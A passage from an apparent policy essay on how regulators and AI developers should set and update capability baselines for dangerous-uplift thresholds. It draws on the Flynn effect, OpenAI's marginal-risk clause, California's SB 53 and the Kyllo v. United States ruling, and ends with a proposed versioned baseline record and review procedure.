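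Flynn (1984), in *The Mean IQ of Americans*, measured the drift using groups who had taken both an older and a newer test. They tended to score higher on the older one, because its norms came from people who had done less well. By combining many such comparisons, he estimated that Americans had gained almost 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. Without this form of linking, repeatedly resetting the average score to 100 would have hidden the rise.

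New test norms can change decisions about people whose ability hasn't changed. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, studied pupils with scores around the cut-off for what is now called intellectual disability. Pupils retested on a renormed test lost 5.6 points on average and were more likely to receive the diagnosis than those retested on the old one. A pupil could gain or lose special support because of when the school bought its tests.

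AI baselines have the same weakness, but updating them to newer tools has the opposite effect, so fewer models cross the line. If people succeed 30% of the time with a model, its uplift over the starting tools might be 20 points. If the regulator then rebases to the tools available after the third release, the uplift falls to 8 points and the model no longer needs safeguards. Reporting "20 points over baseline version 1 and 8 points over baseline version 2" would show that the drop came from the new baseline rather than a change in the model.

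Renorming an intelligence test preserves how a pupil compares with others of the same age, which may be all a school needs to know. But for dangerous capabilities, the absolute level matters too, because a homemade pathogen is just as deadly if a thousand other people have also learned to make it.

### Adjusting safeguards after a rival's release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures biological and chemical capabilities against a fixed date but allows the required safeguards to follow the market. Under its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may make the adjustment only if

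- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The model's classification stays the same regardless of what rivals have released. This makes the clause more transparent than a current-market baseline, under which the same model might appear to pose no risk.

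Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". This includes other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, and public evidence about those models' safeguards. The three conditions don't apply to this ordinary judgement, so OpenAI could in principle accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without announcing an adjustment.

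Critics attacked the clause immediately. Goldman and Kahn quote Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, who thought it foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competition, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said the race was already speeding up. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could set the level for the whole industry, with the others staying just above it. Anterola and colleagues argue more generally that a company with weaker or less verifiable thresholds puts pressure on the others to match it.

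Refusing to provide something may prevent little harm if people can get it elsewhere, depending on the safeguards there. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people want dangerous help and ask OpenAI's model first. Its safeguards stop 95% of them, and everyone they stop turns to an equally capable rival model, whose safeguards stop half. Then 50 people get help from OpenAI's model and 475 from the rival's, for a total of 525. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to stop only 60%, the total would be 700.

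In general, if the two sets of safeguards work independently,

share of people who get help = 1 − (s × r)

where s is the share that OpenAI's safeguards stop and r is the share that the rival's stop. OpenAI's stricter safeguards keep 175 people from getting help in this example. Without the rival they would have kept 350 from it, so the rival has halved their value. If the rival's model has no safeguards, as with an open-weight model whose users have removed them, r is zero and OpenAI's safeguards prevent nothing.

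The calculation assumes that the rival's model is as good as OpenAI's and that everyone tries it. Real attackers may give up after one refusal, and a weaker model may be unable to help them finish. Either possibility would make OpenAI's safeguards more valuable than the calculation implies.

It also shows that only the first of the three conditions could prevent such an adjustment. Safeguards that stop 60% are more protective than the rival's 50%, so they satisfy the third condition, yet another 175 people would get dangerous help. The first condition depends on whether the increase in risk is meaningful, and OpenAI itself judges that. Several companies could each make an adjustment too small to count as meaningful, which would recreate the cumulative problem, this time with safeguards rather than capabilities.

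thezvi has sympathy with both sides. He accepts that a rival's release can change what precautions achieve, and likes the duty to acknowledge an adjustment because it draws attention to the reckless company. But he thinks the clause would be an easy excuse where it doesn't apply, especially if the competitor's model is well behind. He wants OpenAI to name the rival and explain what it did. He also suggests that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and that its precautions should include all of the rival's and more, with a trusted third party or something similar to check. Otherwise two companies could each claim that the other was the reckless one.

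These changes would answer much of the criticism, since the clause is most dangerous where OpenAI judges its own case. But careful companies would still be under pressure to follow careless ones. Anterola and colleagues would remove that pressure with a common minimum that applies to every company and leaves each free to be stricter. They quote Google DeepMind's view that its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

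OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent to the marginal-risk clause, so if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under that clause, it would still have to keep the promises it made in that framework under SB 53.

### Two legal models of updating

For its scheduled review, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations on certain definitions from 2027. Two of those definitions contain fixed numbers that are bound to become outdated. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one that had more than USD 500 million in revenue in the previous year. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it.

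Both considerations would suit a baseline too, but the review doesn't cover the part of the law that works as one, the exclusion for publicly available information. The department may comment on the exclusion, but nobody is required to check each year how much it has expanded as more information becomes public.

An annual recommendation is also slow. If the department reports in January and the legislature passes a bill in September, the new definition might not take effect until the following January, and developers could release several generations of models in the meantime. Leaving the decision to elected politicians causes this delay, but it is reasonable for them to decide who has legal duties. A list of reference tools needs more frequent updates, so a law could set the procedure and let an agency maintain the list.

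The US Supreme Court took a very different approach in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), setting a standard that changes as technology becomes more widely used. In 1992, a federal agent pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and found part of it unusually hot, which suggested that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search, for which police normally need a warrant, because the camera was "not in general public use" and revealed details of the home that police could previously have learned only by going inside.

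Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, was adopted in 1791. But the Court's test also depends on whether a tool is in general public use today, and the two standards can conflict. As Justice Stevens pointed out in dissent, the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, but the protection shrinks under the majority's test. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now sell for a few hundred dollars, so a prosecutor could argue that they are in general public use, even though residents have not agreed to less privacy.

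*Kyllo* also shows how vague such a test can be. Stevens noted that manufacturers had already made thousands of similar cameras and that the public could rent one, but the majority didn't say how many people must use a device before its use is general. In *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, Judge Hand asked what was reasonable rather than what was common.

A baseline that follows the market needs a clear rule for when to add a tool. For example, a tool could be added once 20% of adults have used it in the past month, or once anyone can get it for less than USD 30 a month without vetting. A powerful new model could meet the access test on the day it is released but take years to meet the usage test. The access test suits rules about misuse, because determined people will seek out a tool even if most of the public ignores it.

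### A workable procedure

A regulator or company that wants to rebase could keep a public record for each version of its baseline. This one is invented and continues the example of the five releases, with dates added:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.0, replacing 1.0 |
| Reference tools | Web search and the second model, with its exact version, harness and usage limit |
| Success rate | 18% on the original tasks |
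| Link to version 1.0 | 8 points, with a 95% interval |
| In force | 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028 |
| Events that prompt an early review | A quick test suggests a gain of 3 points or more; a company withdraws or updates a reference tool; a serious incident reveals an ability that the tests missed |
| Decision | Made by a panel independent of the companies whose models it affects, with reasons published within 30 days |

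The version number should appear in every decision that relies on the baseline. For the third model, "the model adds less than 10 points" would be true of version 2.0 but false of version 1.0. The rule should apply its 10-point threshold to the total since version 1.0. Otherwise, rebasing will reset the count, as it did in the first table.

A year is a reasonable life for a baseline that includes AI agents, given how quickly developers' output changed at the company that He and colleagues studied. A baseline without AI can last longer. The rule must also cover what happens if a baseline expires before anyone has approved a replacement. If the old baseline lapsed, a company could escape the rule by delaying the new one. It would be safer to keep using the old baseline to require safeguards, but stop companies from using it to show that a model doesn't need any.

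Events that prompt an early review need numerical criteria wherever possible. A review could also start automatically when the running total comes within 2 points of the threshold. In the example, this happens at the second release, when the total reaches 8 points, which gives the regulator time to prepare before the third model pushes the total over the threshold.

Overlap testing has to happen while both sets of tools still work. Companies often switch off older models, and after that nobody can compare them with the new ones. A regulator could require a company to keep a retired model available to approved researchers for six months. Trials with hundreds of people are too expensive to run for every minor update, so researchers would have to use quick tests to decide which updates need one. Gains too small to trigger a full trial would still show up in the next one, because it would compare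 the new tools with those in the last approved version of the baseline, not with last month's.

OpenAI's governance framework is a useful starting point for deciding who should update a baseline. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once every 12 months, considering changes in models' capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Named officers can propose changes, the legal department oversees them, and two boards or board committees see the important ones. OpenAI publishes those changes and its reasons within 30 days. The procedure is clear, but everyone involved belongs to OpenAI, and it doesn't specifically require anyone to ask whether 2021 is still the right baseline year. If a baseline applies to several companies, an independent panel would be harder to accuse of changing it out of self-interest.

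Most old decisions should stand. Fining a company under version 2.0 when it correctly followed version 1.0 would punish it for failing to predict the future. But safeguard requirements should follow the new baseline, because safeguards protect people from future harm. Suppose someone publishes a better harness that raises success with the second model from 18% to 21%. The model's total uplift becomes 11 points, so it should get safeguards even though it didn't need them on release. Developers can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, which is a good reason to leave a wider margin below the threshold before releasing open weights.

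A decision is easier to revisit if the people making it record what would change it. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. It also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The last exception saves work, but the older model may stay on sale after its successor arrives, and a better harness can make it more dangerous while it remains available.
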